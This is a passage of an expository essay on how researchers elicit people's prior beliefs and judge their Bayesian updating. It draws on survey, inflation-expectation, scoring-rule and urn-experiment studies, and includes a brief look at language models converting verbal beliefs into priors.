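How accurately the chain reveals the prior depends on two assumptions. The first is that people answer with random draws. If the person in the example always gave the most probable length, every answer after the first "10" would be "10", and a researcher would infer that they had never heard of a 20-line poem. The second is that the researcher's likelihood matches the person's. *PriorProbe* (2026), which tries to recover individuals' priors about facial expressions, points out that the chain may otherwise settle on the wrong distribution. Suppose our poetry reader thinks that people nearly always quote one of the first ten lines, however long the poem. They then learn nothing about length from a low line number, and their answers settle at 60% "10" instead of 75%.

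### Sampling with people

Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, asked people for choices instead of guesses. Computers use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. The computer moves from one value to another in small random steps, accepting or rejecting each step according to how probable the two values are. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, had proposed letting a person decide which steps to accept.

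To find out what someone thinks giraffes look like, a researcher has a computer show them two animal shapes and ask which is the giraffe. The computer then makes a slightly different version of the chosen shape at random and asks the person to choose between the two, repeating this for many rounds. The researcher discards the early shapes, which depend on the starting point, and treats the rest as a sample from the person's idea of a giraffe.

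The method works if people choose a new shape x* over the current shape x with probability

f(x*) / (f(x*) + f(x))

where f measures how well a shape fits the category. If one shape fits three times as well as another, the person picks it in 75% of choices between the two. A chain that moves towards the better shape three times as readily as away from it will spend three times as long there.

Psychologists have found that this rule describes many choices between two options fairly well. People who choose more decisively than it predicts would distort the result. If they picked the better shape nine times in ten, the method would recover the square of f. For beliefs about a proportion, the same error would turn a Beta(2,10) prior into Beta(3,19), which implies nearly twice as much prior evidence.

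Sanborn and colleagues first tested the method on categories they had taught the participants, and it recovered them. They then applied it to giraffes, horses, dogs and cats, and to apples, oranges and grapes. The researchers could check the results for the taught categories because they knew what people had learned. No such check exists for beliefs people already hold. When Karduni's team used choices of this kind, the results agreed only weakly with the lines the same people drew.

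A belief that exists independently of the question should affect what people do in a different task. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, people watched simulated pucks collide and later had to slide them to a target by holding down a button. The pucks looked the same except for their colour, but people held the button for different times, as expected if they remembered which puck was heavier. Because they had learned the masses during the experiment, the result shows that a belief can carry over between tasks, but not that people have one before the experiment starts.

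### Evidence that many beliefs are vague

A vague belief is different from a wide prior. Someone with a flat Beta(1,1) prior on the dementia rate puts the chance that it is above 50% at exactly one in two, while someone with a vague belief couldn't say whether that chance is one in two or one in ten.

Most surveys give people no way to express an imprecise probability. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added follow-up questions that did so to the 2016 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans aged 50 and over. People without dementia were asked for the percent chance that they would develop it. Those who gave a number were then asked, "did you mean this as an exact answer or were you rounding or approximating?" Those who said they were rounding or approximating were told, "Now please try without rounding or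 approximating your answer." The interviewer then repeated the original question and added that anyone uncertain about the chances could give a range, such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

Of the 1,255 respondents with usable answers, 35% said their number was exact, 14% had rounded but could give a precise number, and 46.5% gave a range. The rest were impossible to classify. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide.

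Giustinelli's team has evidence against the idea that people give a range simply because an interviewer offers one. More educated respondents were less likely to round but more likely to give a range, which wouldn't be expected if ranges came from confusion about percentages. In the journal version, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) also report that rounding and ranges became much less common when respondents assumed they knew whether they would develop dementia and then estimated their chances of needing or insuring long-term care. They were still offered a range, so their vagueness seems to come largely from not knowing whether they will develop dementia.

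The ranges don't fit a stored belief perfectly, though. Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that excluded their own first number, usually by more than five points. Someone who believes "10% to 30%" and must give one number should give one inside that range. As a working assumption, Giustinelli and colleagues treat the first number as a hasty, error-prone version of the belief that people expressed after some thought. The data are equally consistent with people making up one answer and then making up another when the interviewer pressed them.

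Another 78 people first volunteered a range and then had to choose a single number. Over 90% chose a number inside their range. This group was more consistent, but it takes little effort to stay within a range you have just stated.

The first numbers also erred towards the middle of the scale. Among people who ended with a precise probability, those who settled on 0% had started, on average, between 10% and 20%, and those who settled on high probabilities had started lower. The sampling models predict this pattern, so some of the mismatch may come from the way people turn a belief into a number.

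### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Philosophers and statisticians have long had a way to represent such beliefs. In the 1970s, Isaac Levi described a person's state of belief as a set of probability distributions, all of which the person regards as permissible. His sets are convex, which means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probability gives an event a range of probabilities and defines the ends of the range by bets. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell one. Someone whose range is 10% to 40% would buy at 10 cents or less, sell at 40 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between.

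The person updates by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Suppose a reader's belief about how common dementia is in assisted-living centres carries the weight of 20 imagined residents, but the reader can't say whether 2 or 8 of them have the disease. The set then runs from Beta(2,18) to Beta(8,12).

| Data shown | Lowest posterior mean | Highest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
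| 2 of 5 | 16% | 40% |
| 66 of 158 | 38% | 42% |
| 420 of 1,000 | 41% | 42% |

With 158 residents, the reader's vagueness hardly matters, and a researcher could make them state a single prior with little harm. With five residents it matters a great deal, because any answer from 16% to 40% would be consistent with Bayes' rule and a score based on one prior would penalise most of those answers.

Updating a set of priors works less well when the set includes 0% or 100%. Half of the people who gave Giustinelli's team a range put its lower end at 0%. If they meant exactly 0%, no evidence could raise that lower end, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would turn a range of 0% to 40% into 0% to 73%, so good evidence would widen the range. Some theorists avoid this by discarding the distributions that made the evidence improbable, but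 this requires choosing a cutoff. Respondents who answered 0 probably meant "very small."

Vague beliefs also change what a researcher can predict. Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of buying long-term care insurance. Suppose the insurance makes a person 30 units better off if they develop dementia and 10 units worse off if they don't. Someone with a precise probability of dementia should buy if it is above 10/(30 + 10), or 25%. If their range is instead 10% to 40%, Bayesian theory recommends buying at the probabilities above 25% and not buying at those below, so it doesn't predict a single choice.

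### Beliefs made when the question comes

A more radical view is that people often have no distribution at all, precise or vague. Szollosi, Donkin and Newell (2022), in *Toward nonprobabilistic explanations of learning and decision-making*, argue that ideas such as sampling and probability distributions should play only a minor part in explaining how people learn. They analyse a gamble in which someone chooses repeatedly between the same options. Before a person can form a distribution of payoffs, they have to decide what they are trying to predict and whether the payoffs are random or follow a pattern. These steps aren't probabilistic, and a model that starts with a distribution leaves them out. On this account, people come up with hypotheses and evaluate them, and the idea that payoffs are random draws is only one of many hypotheses they might consider.

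On this view, our chart reader may know several things about care homes without having any distribution over the dementia rate. If asked for a number, they might reason that people often move into care homes because of memory problems, and answer "40%". If the form had first asked how many residents are there because of a broken hip, they might have put the dementia rate at 15%. In *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett defend the related theory that people facing deep uncertainty rely on stories about what causes what, and on how those stories feel, rather than on probabilities.

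Defenders of Bayesian models reply that the sampling theories of Sanborn and Chater don't require stored probabilities, and that a mind that imagines cases when asked is also constructing its answer. Xue and Rahnev add that a Bayesian model could still describe the problem people are solving even if they never apply Bayes' rule explicitly. These replies support Bayesian models in general, but they give little reason to treat a number on a slider as a belief the person held before being asked.

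Iterated learning is harder for the constructive view to explain. If people make up an answer each time, the view must still account for why their answers about films and poems end up distributed much as real films and poems are. The obvious explanation is that people construct the answers from a good store of remembered cases, in which case at least those memories existed before the question. Whether people construct their answers matters more in practice when they remember few relevant cases, as is probably true of most people for dementia rates or the mental health of tech workers.

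### What would settle it

Each view makes different predictions about what happens when researchers ask more than once.

| If the prior is | Same question weeks later | Different method | Offer of a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and precise | Same answer, apart from random error | Same distribution | Refusal, or a narrow range |
| Stored but vague | Different numbers inside a stable range | Numbers inside the same range | A similar range each time |
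| Made up when asked | Depends on what comes to mind | Depends on the wording | Ranges that often exclude earlier answers |

Asking people the same question twice in one session isn't enough to show that they already held a prior, because they remember what they said. Waiting weeks between sessions solves that problem, but the first interview may itself create a belief that the person then keeps. A study could check for this by asking some people in both sessions and others only in the second. If the second answers of people asked twice are more precise than those of people asked once, or more consistent with the rest of what they know, the first interview has probably influenced them. The Health and Retirement Study interviews the same people every two years and already repeats many of its probability questions, so it could also repeat the dementia module.

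A stricter test would be whether a prior measured in one task predicts a person's answers in another. A researcher could infer each person's prior from a long series of choices on one day, then show them a chart on another day and ask only for a posterior. If people hold priors before they are asked, the inferred prior should predict that posterior, without any adjustment, better than a flat prior or another participant's prior. In Kim's 2019 studies, by contrast, each person gave both the prior and the posterior on the same interface in a single session. Showing each person charts with several sample sizes would also help to separate a strong prior from distrust of the data.

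Such a study should include topics people know well, such as lifespans, and topics they have almost certainly never considered. If answers about an obscure topic were as stable as answers about lifespans, the researchers would have reason to suspect that they were measuring habits of answering, such as a preference for round numbers or narrow intervals.

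## Whether people can state their priors when prompted

Even people who hold a prior may never have expressed it as a distribution. The numbers they enter on a form can safely stand in for the prior only if they resemble it and if another sensible way of asking would have produced roughly the same numbers.

### From an answer to a distribution

Researchers ask people easier questions than what α and β are, then fit a Beta curve to the answers. Suppose a reader's best guess for the dementia rate is 15%, and the reader is 80% sure that the true rate is between 10% and 20%. The researcher puts the peak of the curve at 15% and treats the belief as if it came from observing n residents, 15% of whom had dementia. This gives α = 1 + 0.15n and β = 1 + 0.85n. The researcher then tries different values of n until the curve puts 80% of its probability between 10% and 20%.

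| Imagined residents (n) | Prior | Probability between 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Beta(4,18) | 48% |
| 40 | Beta(7,35) | 63% |
| 80 | Beta(13,69) | 79% |
| 200 | Beta(31,171) | 95% |

This reader's prior is therefore close to Beta(13,69), as if they had met 80 residents and found 12 with dementia. A reader who gave the same guess and interval but was 95% sure of the interval would have a prior equivalent to having met 200 residents, and one who was 50% sure would have a prior equivalent to having met about 20. Researchers who ask only for a "likely range" have to guess how sure the reader is of it.

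Kim and colleagues' four interfaces included an interval method like this one, balls in bins, and lists of possible values. Researchers can also ask people for quantiles, such as the value they think has a 90% chance of being above the truth, or ask how likely the truth is to exceed a given value. In another method, people choose between pictures of possible datasets. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) traces methods that rely on such samples back to the statistician Robert Winkler's comparison of ways to elicit Beta priors.

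### Reporting a distribution that the researcher already knows

Any of these methods is hard to test because nobody can look up what a person really believes. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, avoided this problem by supplying the information themselves. They showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked what another 100 draws from the same bag would look like. One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten bins. Another imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and stated the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th.

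The bins worked much better than the direct questions. Answers read off the bins were wrong by 0.94 units on average, compared with 2.09 for the direct questions, and 49% were exactly right, compared with 26%. About 60% of the people who answered the direct questions contradicted themselves by giving values that fell at some point as they moved up the line. Even after the researchers discarded the contradictory answers, the average error for the direct questions was 26% larger than for the bins. Showing the same numbers in a different order shifted the direct answers by 1.2 units, but the bin answers by only 0.4.

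People had evidently absorbed the distribution, and their answers to the direct questions left out much of what they knew. But they had seen the numbers within the previous minute or so, and the ten bins matched the ten possible values. A reader's idea of the dementia rate comes from years of scattered impressions, and nobody has told the reader which values are possible. *Lay Understanding of Illness Probability Distributions* comes closer to that situation. People in that study gave whole distributions of how long illnesses last, and for at least some illnesses they got both the average and the shape about right.

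The results in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events* are less encouraging. Urminsky asked people for the distributions of results such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. People gave extreme results too much probability whatever the elicitation method, and experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

When people are unsure of the facts themselves, the distributions they state tend to be too narrow. In research that Goldstein and Rothschild review, intervals that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time often did so 50% of the time or less. For a bell curve, an interval that contains the answer 50% of the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. A researcher who took the stated interval literally would therefore credit the person with about six times as much prior evidence as they have.

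That might mean only that people are too sure of themselves, in which case the stated prior accurately reports an overconfident belief. But Soll, Palley and colleagues found that their participants knew they were ignorant of some relevant facts and left that ignorance out of their distributions because they didn't know how to include it. If chart readers do the same, they will seem to hold firmer priors than they do, and will appear to overreact to data when they are only acting on doubts that the form didn't capture.

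### The same households, asked twice

Economists have the best evidence on whether the format matters, because central banks need to know what inflation the public expects. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that surveys should ask for full probability distributions, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and several other central banks now do. In the New York survey, people divide 100% probability among ten ranges, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more.

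Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, used these bins to survey several thousand American households in November 2020. They also asked the same households to name a low, a medium and a high inflation rate for the coming year and say how likely each was. Actual inflation at the time was 1.2%.

The average expectation was 2.5% with the bins, 4.1% with the scenarios, and 3.6% when households gave a single number. Only 4.6% of households treated the same lowest and highest values as possible in both formats, and the two ranges overlapped by about a third on average. For unemployment, the overlap was almost 60%, but the endpoints still matched for only about one household in twenty.

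Uncertainty differed even more. The paper's introduction describes the scenario answers as the more uncertain ones, but its own table gives the reverse: the average standard deviation was 4.0 percentage points with the bins and 1.4 with the scenarios. (These averages limit the influence of extreme answers. Without that adjustment, the figures are 4.2 and 3.5, which still makes the bins the more uncertain format.)

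The bins seem to have led people to consider outcomes they otherwise wouldn't have. About 29% of households gave some probability to all ten ranges, including deflation of 12% or more, which last happened in 1921. The average household put the chance of falling prices at up to a third with the bins, but at about 1% with the scenarios. The bins also stop at 12%, so a household that expected 20% inflation could not report it. Perhaps for both reasons, a household's single-number forecast explained 61% of the variation in the scenario averages but only 5% in the bin averages.

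The scenarios had problems too, since 26% of households in effect named only one inflation rate. Boctor and colleagues still lean towards them.

These differences are large enough to reverse a judgment about whether someone reasoned correctly. Suppose a household held the average belief and then read a forecast of 7% inflation with a standard error of 2 points. If the beliefs are bell curves, the formula for weighing a blurred view against a prior also applies, with the forecast's standard error as σ, so the prior's weight is 2² / (2² + σ₀²).

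| Format | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Weight of the prior | Normative posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 2.5% | 4.0 | 20% | 6.1% |
| Scenarios | 4.1% | 1.4 | 67% | 5.1% |

If the household now expects 5.6%, it has moved too little by the first standard and too far by the second.

### Choices instead of probabilities

In the Bundesbank paper *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025) avoid asking people for probabilities. In their midpoint method, a person first gives the lowest and highest inflation rates they think possible. Suppose these are 0% and 20%. The computer then asks whether inflation is more likely to be below or above 10%. If the person says above, it tries 15%. If they now say below, it tries 12.5%, and if they say below again, it settles on 11.25% as the median, the point where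 the two sides seem about equally likely. The computer then splits each half in the same way to find the quartiles.

In an American survey of 4,018 people in November 2024, when inflation was 2.6%, the researchers randomly gave people either the midpoint method or the New York bins. The average standard deviation was 1.30 points with the midpoint method and 3.36 with the bins. Respondents put the probability of deflation at 4% with the midpoint method and 17% with the bins.

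The researchers then calculated the chance of deflation implied by each person's answers, showed it to them without saying where it came from, and asked whether it seemed right. With the bins, 46% of people agreed with the figure and 42% said it should be lower. With the midpoint method, 56% agreed and 26% said it should be higher. Agreement was low with both methods, given that the figure came from answers people had given moments before. It was lower with the bins, and most of those who disagreed thought the figure was too high, as the invented-deflation explanation predicts.

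Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also tested both methods on a question with a known answer. People saw 20 numbers drawn from a set of 100, some of them negative, and stated their beliefs about the next draw. The true chance of a negative number was 21% for one set and 26% for another. The bin method overstated this chance by 11 percentage points for both sets, while the midpoint method understated it by 3 and 10 points, respectively. The midpoint method also came closer to the true average and spread.

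Goldstein and Rothschild's bins probably worked better than these because of their scale. Their bins covered exactly the values that people had seen, whereas half of the New York bins were for negative values. People seem to take the bins as a hint about what is plausible. In the Bundesbank team's British survey, bins centred on each person's own forecast produced much the same average as the midpoint method and about half as much deflation as the standard bins, although people still seemed far more uncertain than with the midpoint method. A chart designer who asks for a percentage with bins from 0% to 100% runs a similar risk, because a reader who thinks anything above 30% absurd still sees all the bins above it.

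A good measure of belief should also predict what people do. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues randomly gave some people professional forecasts to shift their expectations, then asked whether it was a good time to buy durable goods, property or a car. People who expect higher prices should be keener to buy now. Expectations measured with the midpoint method had a positive effect for all three, but those measured with the bins had a negative effect for property and no reliable effect for the other two. The study did not measure actual purchases.

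### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People like round numbers, and Boctor and colleagues warn that open-ended answers may cluster at multiples of five. Rounding usually has little effect on a best guess, but it often changes the weight of a prior substantially. If our reader says "80% sure" but would accept anything from 75% to 85%, the prior could be worth anywhere from about 70 to 105 imagined residents.

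An answer of 50% is harder to interpret. Survey researchers have long suspected that some people who give it mean "I don't know", as in the everyday phrase "it's fifty-fifty", rather than an even chance. Suppose a reader with no idea about dementia rates guesses 15% because the form requires a number, then says there is a 50% chance that the truth is between 10% and 20%. The software would convert this ignorance into a prior equivalent to data on about 20 residents. A reader who thought every rate equally likely would put the chance of that range at 10%, and their prior would be equivalent to no data.

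A researcher can reduce this problem by offering a "don't know" button or by asking a follow-up question, as Giustinelli's team did when they let people replace a single number with a range. Dropping every answer of 50% would be a mistake, since some people mean it.

### Paying people to be honest

Economists often pay participants for accurate beliefs, on the theory that money makes people think harder and discourages careless answers. The payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, one under which people do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. In the quadratic rule, a person who reports probability q for an event receives

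1 − (1 − q)² if it happens, and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

If the person's true belief is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. If the rule pays in money, people who dislike risk may still report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because that narrows the gap between the two payments. The binarized scoring rule, a newer version, therefore uses the formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who just wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

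In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether students would accurately report a probability they had been told, such as an 8 in 10 chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one. The prize was $8.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance if red is really 80% likely |
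|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When students could see their chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of their reports were false, even though the right answer was on the screen. The share was 21.7% among students told only that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The better-informed students' false reports tended to err towards 50%, unlike those of the other group. In another version, students learned about the payments only from feedback at the end of each round, and the share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

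The chances in the table may explain this. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point but raises the chance of winning on the unlikely colour from 36% to 51%, which feels like good protection for a small loss. One participant explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened.

The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Men's greater overconfidence helped to explain the gap when participants weren't told the payment details, but the difference in confidence disappeared when they were. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a review by the same researchers (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular elicitation methods discourage honest reports.

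The practical lesson is to tell people that honesty pays and leave out the numbers. Even then, about one report in five was wrong, though people only had to repeat a probability. We should expect at least that much noise when people have to work out the probability themselves.

### Do experts do better?

Lack of practice might explain much of this, so it helps to look at people who set priors as part of their work. For *Prior Setting in Practice*, Sarma and Kay (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom knew Bayesian statistics well, and interviewed nine of them. All 50 read the same description of an experiment on whether standing in an expansive pose makes people take more risks. The experiment measured risk-taking by how many times participants pumped up a virtual balloon, which could burst at any moment, up to 128 pumps. The surveyed researchers then used an interactive chart to set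 priors for the typical number of pumps and for the ratio between the two poses.

Their priors varied widely. Many followed the standard advice to choose a "weakly informative" prior, which rules out absurd values but deliberately includes less than the researcher knows. Of the 26 who seemed to follow it for the ratio, at least one chose the narrowest curve that the interface allowed and at least five chose the widest. With a bell curve, the narrowest setting means that the pose almost certainly changes the number of pumps by a factor of less than 1.5, and the widest allows a factor of about 7. For the typical number of pumps, 7 of the 22 priors that seemed weakly informative put more than 5% of their probability on counts above 128, which were impossible.

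Some of the variation reflects real disagreement. Researchers who knew how many psychology findings had failed to replicate expected a small effect and set narrow priors. Some came from differences in method. Some researchers matched the centre of the curve to a likely value, some matched its tails to an interval, and some judged by eye how much of the curve lay beyond a certain point. In Sarma and Kay's interviews, the choice of method depended partly on which chart people were using, but in the survey the type of chart made no substantial difference to the priors.

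Expertise therefore helps people understand what a distribution is, but two people who describe their beliefs in the same words may still draw different curves.

### Asking again five minutes later

Another check is whether people give the same answer when asked again. In the Tetris study by Gupta and colleagues, beliefs about correlations showed no overall drift, but individual answers changed a good deal. On a scale from −1 to +1, only 31% of second answers were within 0.05 of the first, and 47% were within 0.1. Almost 70% fell inside the range the person had first given as plausible, but this is a lenient test because many of those ranges were wide.

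People had just formed these posteriors from a chart that contradicted their expectations, so long-held priors may well be steadier. Some of the movement also came from people changing their minds. In 28 of the 303 answers, people said they had gone back to their original view because they had thought about it more or had begun to doubt the data. In another 12, they had forgotten what the chart showed. A researcher who sees only the two numbers can't tell a change of mind from a mouse error, and a dashboard study would treat both as belief updating.

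### Describing a belief in words

If sliders and bins distort beliefs, people might do better to say what they think in ordinary language and let a language model produce the distribution. *LLM-BI* (2025) used a model to turn statements such as "My best guess is around 1.5 or 2" into priors for a statistical analysis. *LLM-Prior* (2025) did the same for beliefs about a coin. For someone who was "very certain" that a coin was unfair and landed heads most of the time, the model produced Beta(18,2), as though the person had seen 17 heads in 18 tosses.

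In *LLM-Prior*, a "quite confident" belief centred on a fair coin became Beta(5,5). That prior carries only as much information as eight tosses, and it gives a 47% chance that the coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. Most people who call themselves quite confident that a coin is fair would probably find this far too vague. *LLM-Prior* presents the conversions as correct, but testing them would mean showing them to the people whose beliefs they are meant to express, as the Bundesbank team did with its deflation figures.

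A person's words can still help set a useful prior. *HapBO* (2026) uses a language model to set priors for a program that decides which experiment to try next. On a neuroscience problem, the model's own prior brought no improvement. After a human expert added one informative sentence, the program matched the standard method's final result in less than half as many trials. The resulting prior could have helped the search without closely matching the expert's belief.

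The model may also fill the gaps in a vague statement with its own assumptions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to act as experts and found that their intervals were far too narrow. A person who says "fairly common, I suppose" could end up with a confident prior that came mostly from the model. The system could reduce this risk by asking follow-up questions and showing the person what their answer implied, for example "So you'd be surprised if it were above 30%?"

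### Which uses can tolerate the noise

With enough data, an error in a stated prior matters little, and so does vagueness. Suppose our reader sincerely guessed 15%, but the form overstated their confidence, so the researcher recorded Beta(13,69) instead of the correct Beta(4,18). After a chart showing 66 cases among 158 residents, the normative posterior mean is 33% with the recorded prior and 39% with the correct one. After a chart showing 420 cases among 1,000 residents, the means are 40% and 41%. A reader who still says 20% after the larger chart has ignored most of the evidence under either prior.

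Averages are also fairly reliable when everyone answers in the same format. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller compared five methods for online surveys in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys* (2021) and found that one proposed by Manski reliably measured the average citizen's distribution. A survey can use such averages to track whether expectations are rising, and a newsroom can use them to find which facts its readers get most wrong. Comparing a group that answered with bins to one that answered with scenarios would be risky, because the format alone moved inflation expectations by 1.6 points.

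Designers most often want to compare two charts. If the researcher assigns people to the charts at random and asks both groups the same questions, the question format distorts both groups' answers, and a difference in how far people moved is probably real. Calling one chart more Bayesian is riskier, because the ranking can depend on how the researcher asked for the prior. In the inflation example, the normative posterior is 6.1% when the prior comes from bins and 5.1% when it comes from scenarios. If one chart leaves people expecting 5.3% and another leaves them expecting 5.9%, the first is closer to the scenario posterior and the second is closer to the bin posterior.

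Judgments about whether an individual updated correctly are the least reliable, especially when there are few data. If a dashboard showed a reader a chart of 20 residents and then displayed "you have underreacted", the apparent underreaction would often come from error in eliciting the reader's prior. Researchers could guard against this by eliciting the prior in two formats and calling an update mistaken only if it is wrong under both, although many people would then get no verdict.

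## How people depart from Bayes' rule, and whether the departures are errors

Researchers can't be sure that someone updated wrongly if they are unsure of that person's prior. Psychologists and economists often avoid this problem by supplying the prior. In the usual experiment, a computer picks one of two urns with a stated probability, draws some chips from it and shows them to the participant, who then says how likely it is that the chips came from each urn. The participant knows what each urn contains, so Bayes' rule gives one correct answer, at least in theory.

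### Weights on the evidence and on the prior

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced the standard way to measure departures from that answer. He took logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and gave each term a weight:

log(posterior odds) = c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(prior odds)

Researchers estimate c and d by regression from many answers. For a Bayesian, both equal 1. If c is below 1, people treat the evidence as weaker than it is. If d is below 1, they underuse the prior, a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

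Suppose the prior is 50%, the likelihood ratio is 16 and c is 0.5. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so d has no effect. Halving the logarithm of 16 gives the logarithm of 4, so the person updates by a factor of 4 instead of 16 and answers 80% instead of the 94% that Bayes' rule gives.

People can underweight the evidence and the prior at the same time. Suppose the prior is 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 16. A Bayesian multiplies 4 by 16 and gets odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%. A person who gives both the prior and the evidence a weight of 0.5 takes the square root of each number, multiplies 2 by 4, and gets odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%.

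### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

Ward Edwards gave the best-known example of underweighted evidence. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. Someone draws twelve chips from an urn chosen at random, and eight are red. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the urn is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Together the twelve chips multiply the odds by about 30, which makes the probability 97%. Edwards reported that most people say 70% or 80%, which implies a c between 0.25 and 0.41. He called this conservatism and attributed it to the difficulty of combining many pieces of evidence.

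Later work mostly agrees that people under-react to evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) starts from a 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin, who concluded that under-reaction "is by far the dominant direction of bias". Benjamin also pooled 16 papers that used the urn design. For problems with a 50% prior, c was 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. At 0.20, a likelihood ratio of 16 moves someone from 50% to only 64%. People came much closer to Bayes' rule after a single draw, with an average c of 0.70.

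These averages may describe few individuals. In several experiments that showed evidence piece by piece, between a third and a half of participants didn't change their answer after a new piece. If half of a group ignored the evidence and the other half used it perfectly, the regression would give a c of 0.5, although nobody gave the evidence half its proper weight.

The usual example of base-rate neglect is the cab problem. In a city, 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness to a night-time accident, who gets the colour right 80% of the time in tests, says the cab was green. The prior odds of a green cab are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the cab was green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel posed the problem in 1980, about 10% of respondents came close to that figure. The most common answer, from 36%, was 80%, which ignores the mix of cabs.

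Kahneman and Tversky had found something similar in 1973. They asked people how likely it was that a man in a short description was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description was drawn at random from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group was told the reverse. Whatever the description, the odds should have differed between the groups by a factor of 5.4. The average answers were 50% and 55%, a factor of 1.2, which implies a d of about 0.12. People who got no description gave the base rate correctly, so they understood it but mostly ignored it when they had a description.

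People with a strong prior can update in the wrong direction. In a 1992 study by Griffin and Tversky, people were given a prior of 90% for one hypothesis, and six of ten draws also favoured it. Each favourable draw multiplied the odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divided them by 1.5, so the correct answer was 95%. The median answer was 70%, which is below the prior even though the draws supported the hypothesis.

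In Benjamin's pooled data, d was 0.60, so people treated a prior of 90% as if it were about 79%. But the cab problem shows that people's use of a base rate also depends heavily on whether they think it is relevant. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the problem so that 85% of cab accidents involved blue cabs, far fewer people ignored the figure. Someone who ignored the base rate in the original version may have doubted that the mix of cabs in the city matched the mix on the road that night.

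### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Conservatism seems to conflict with everyday experience, in which people often jump to conclusions. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had missed this because their evidence was too strong. When those experiments used a single draw from one of two mirror-image urns, the draw pointed to the right urn at least 60% of the time.

In a 2021 experiment, 500 online participants saw a green deck with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with more diamonds by the same margin. A computer picked a deck at random and dealt one card, and participants estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The mix of suits ranged from nearly even, which made the card very weak evidence, to about 95% one suit. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the percentages hard to work out exactly.

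Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people updated on average as though it were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table applies that formula to some round numbers.

| Share of the matching suit in the deck | Bayesian answer | Answer from the fitted formula | Weight on the evidence (c) |
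|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The over-reaction to weak evidence is less than two percentage points, which would hardly matter for one card but could add up for someone who follows the news every day. A person who reacted this way to ten cards, all pointing to the same 51% deck, would reach 68% instead of the 60% that Bayes' rule gives.

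When the two decks were identical, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people weren't just avoiding that number. A 2024 follow-up with 500 new participants used priors of 25%, 33% and 50% and found the same pattern, with very little base-rate neglect.

The researchers then asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each shot in an imaginary game, and compared their answers with estimates from a calculator based on real games. A basket is weak evidence about the result in the first quarter and strong evidence in the fourth. Fans over-reacted early in the game and under-reacted late.

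Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence because they know which way to update but have only a rough idea of how far. If they can't tell whether evidence is weak or strong, a moderate update is sensible, but it will be too large for weak evidence and too small for strong. Chart readers who treat samples of 158 and 750,000 as similar evidence may be doing the same.

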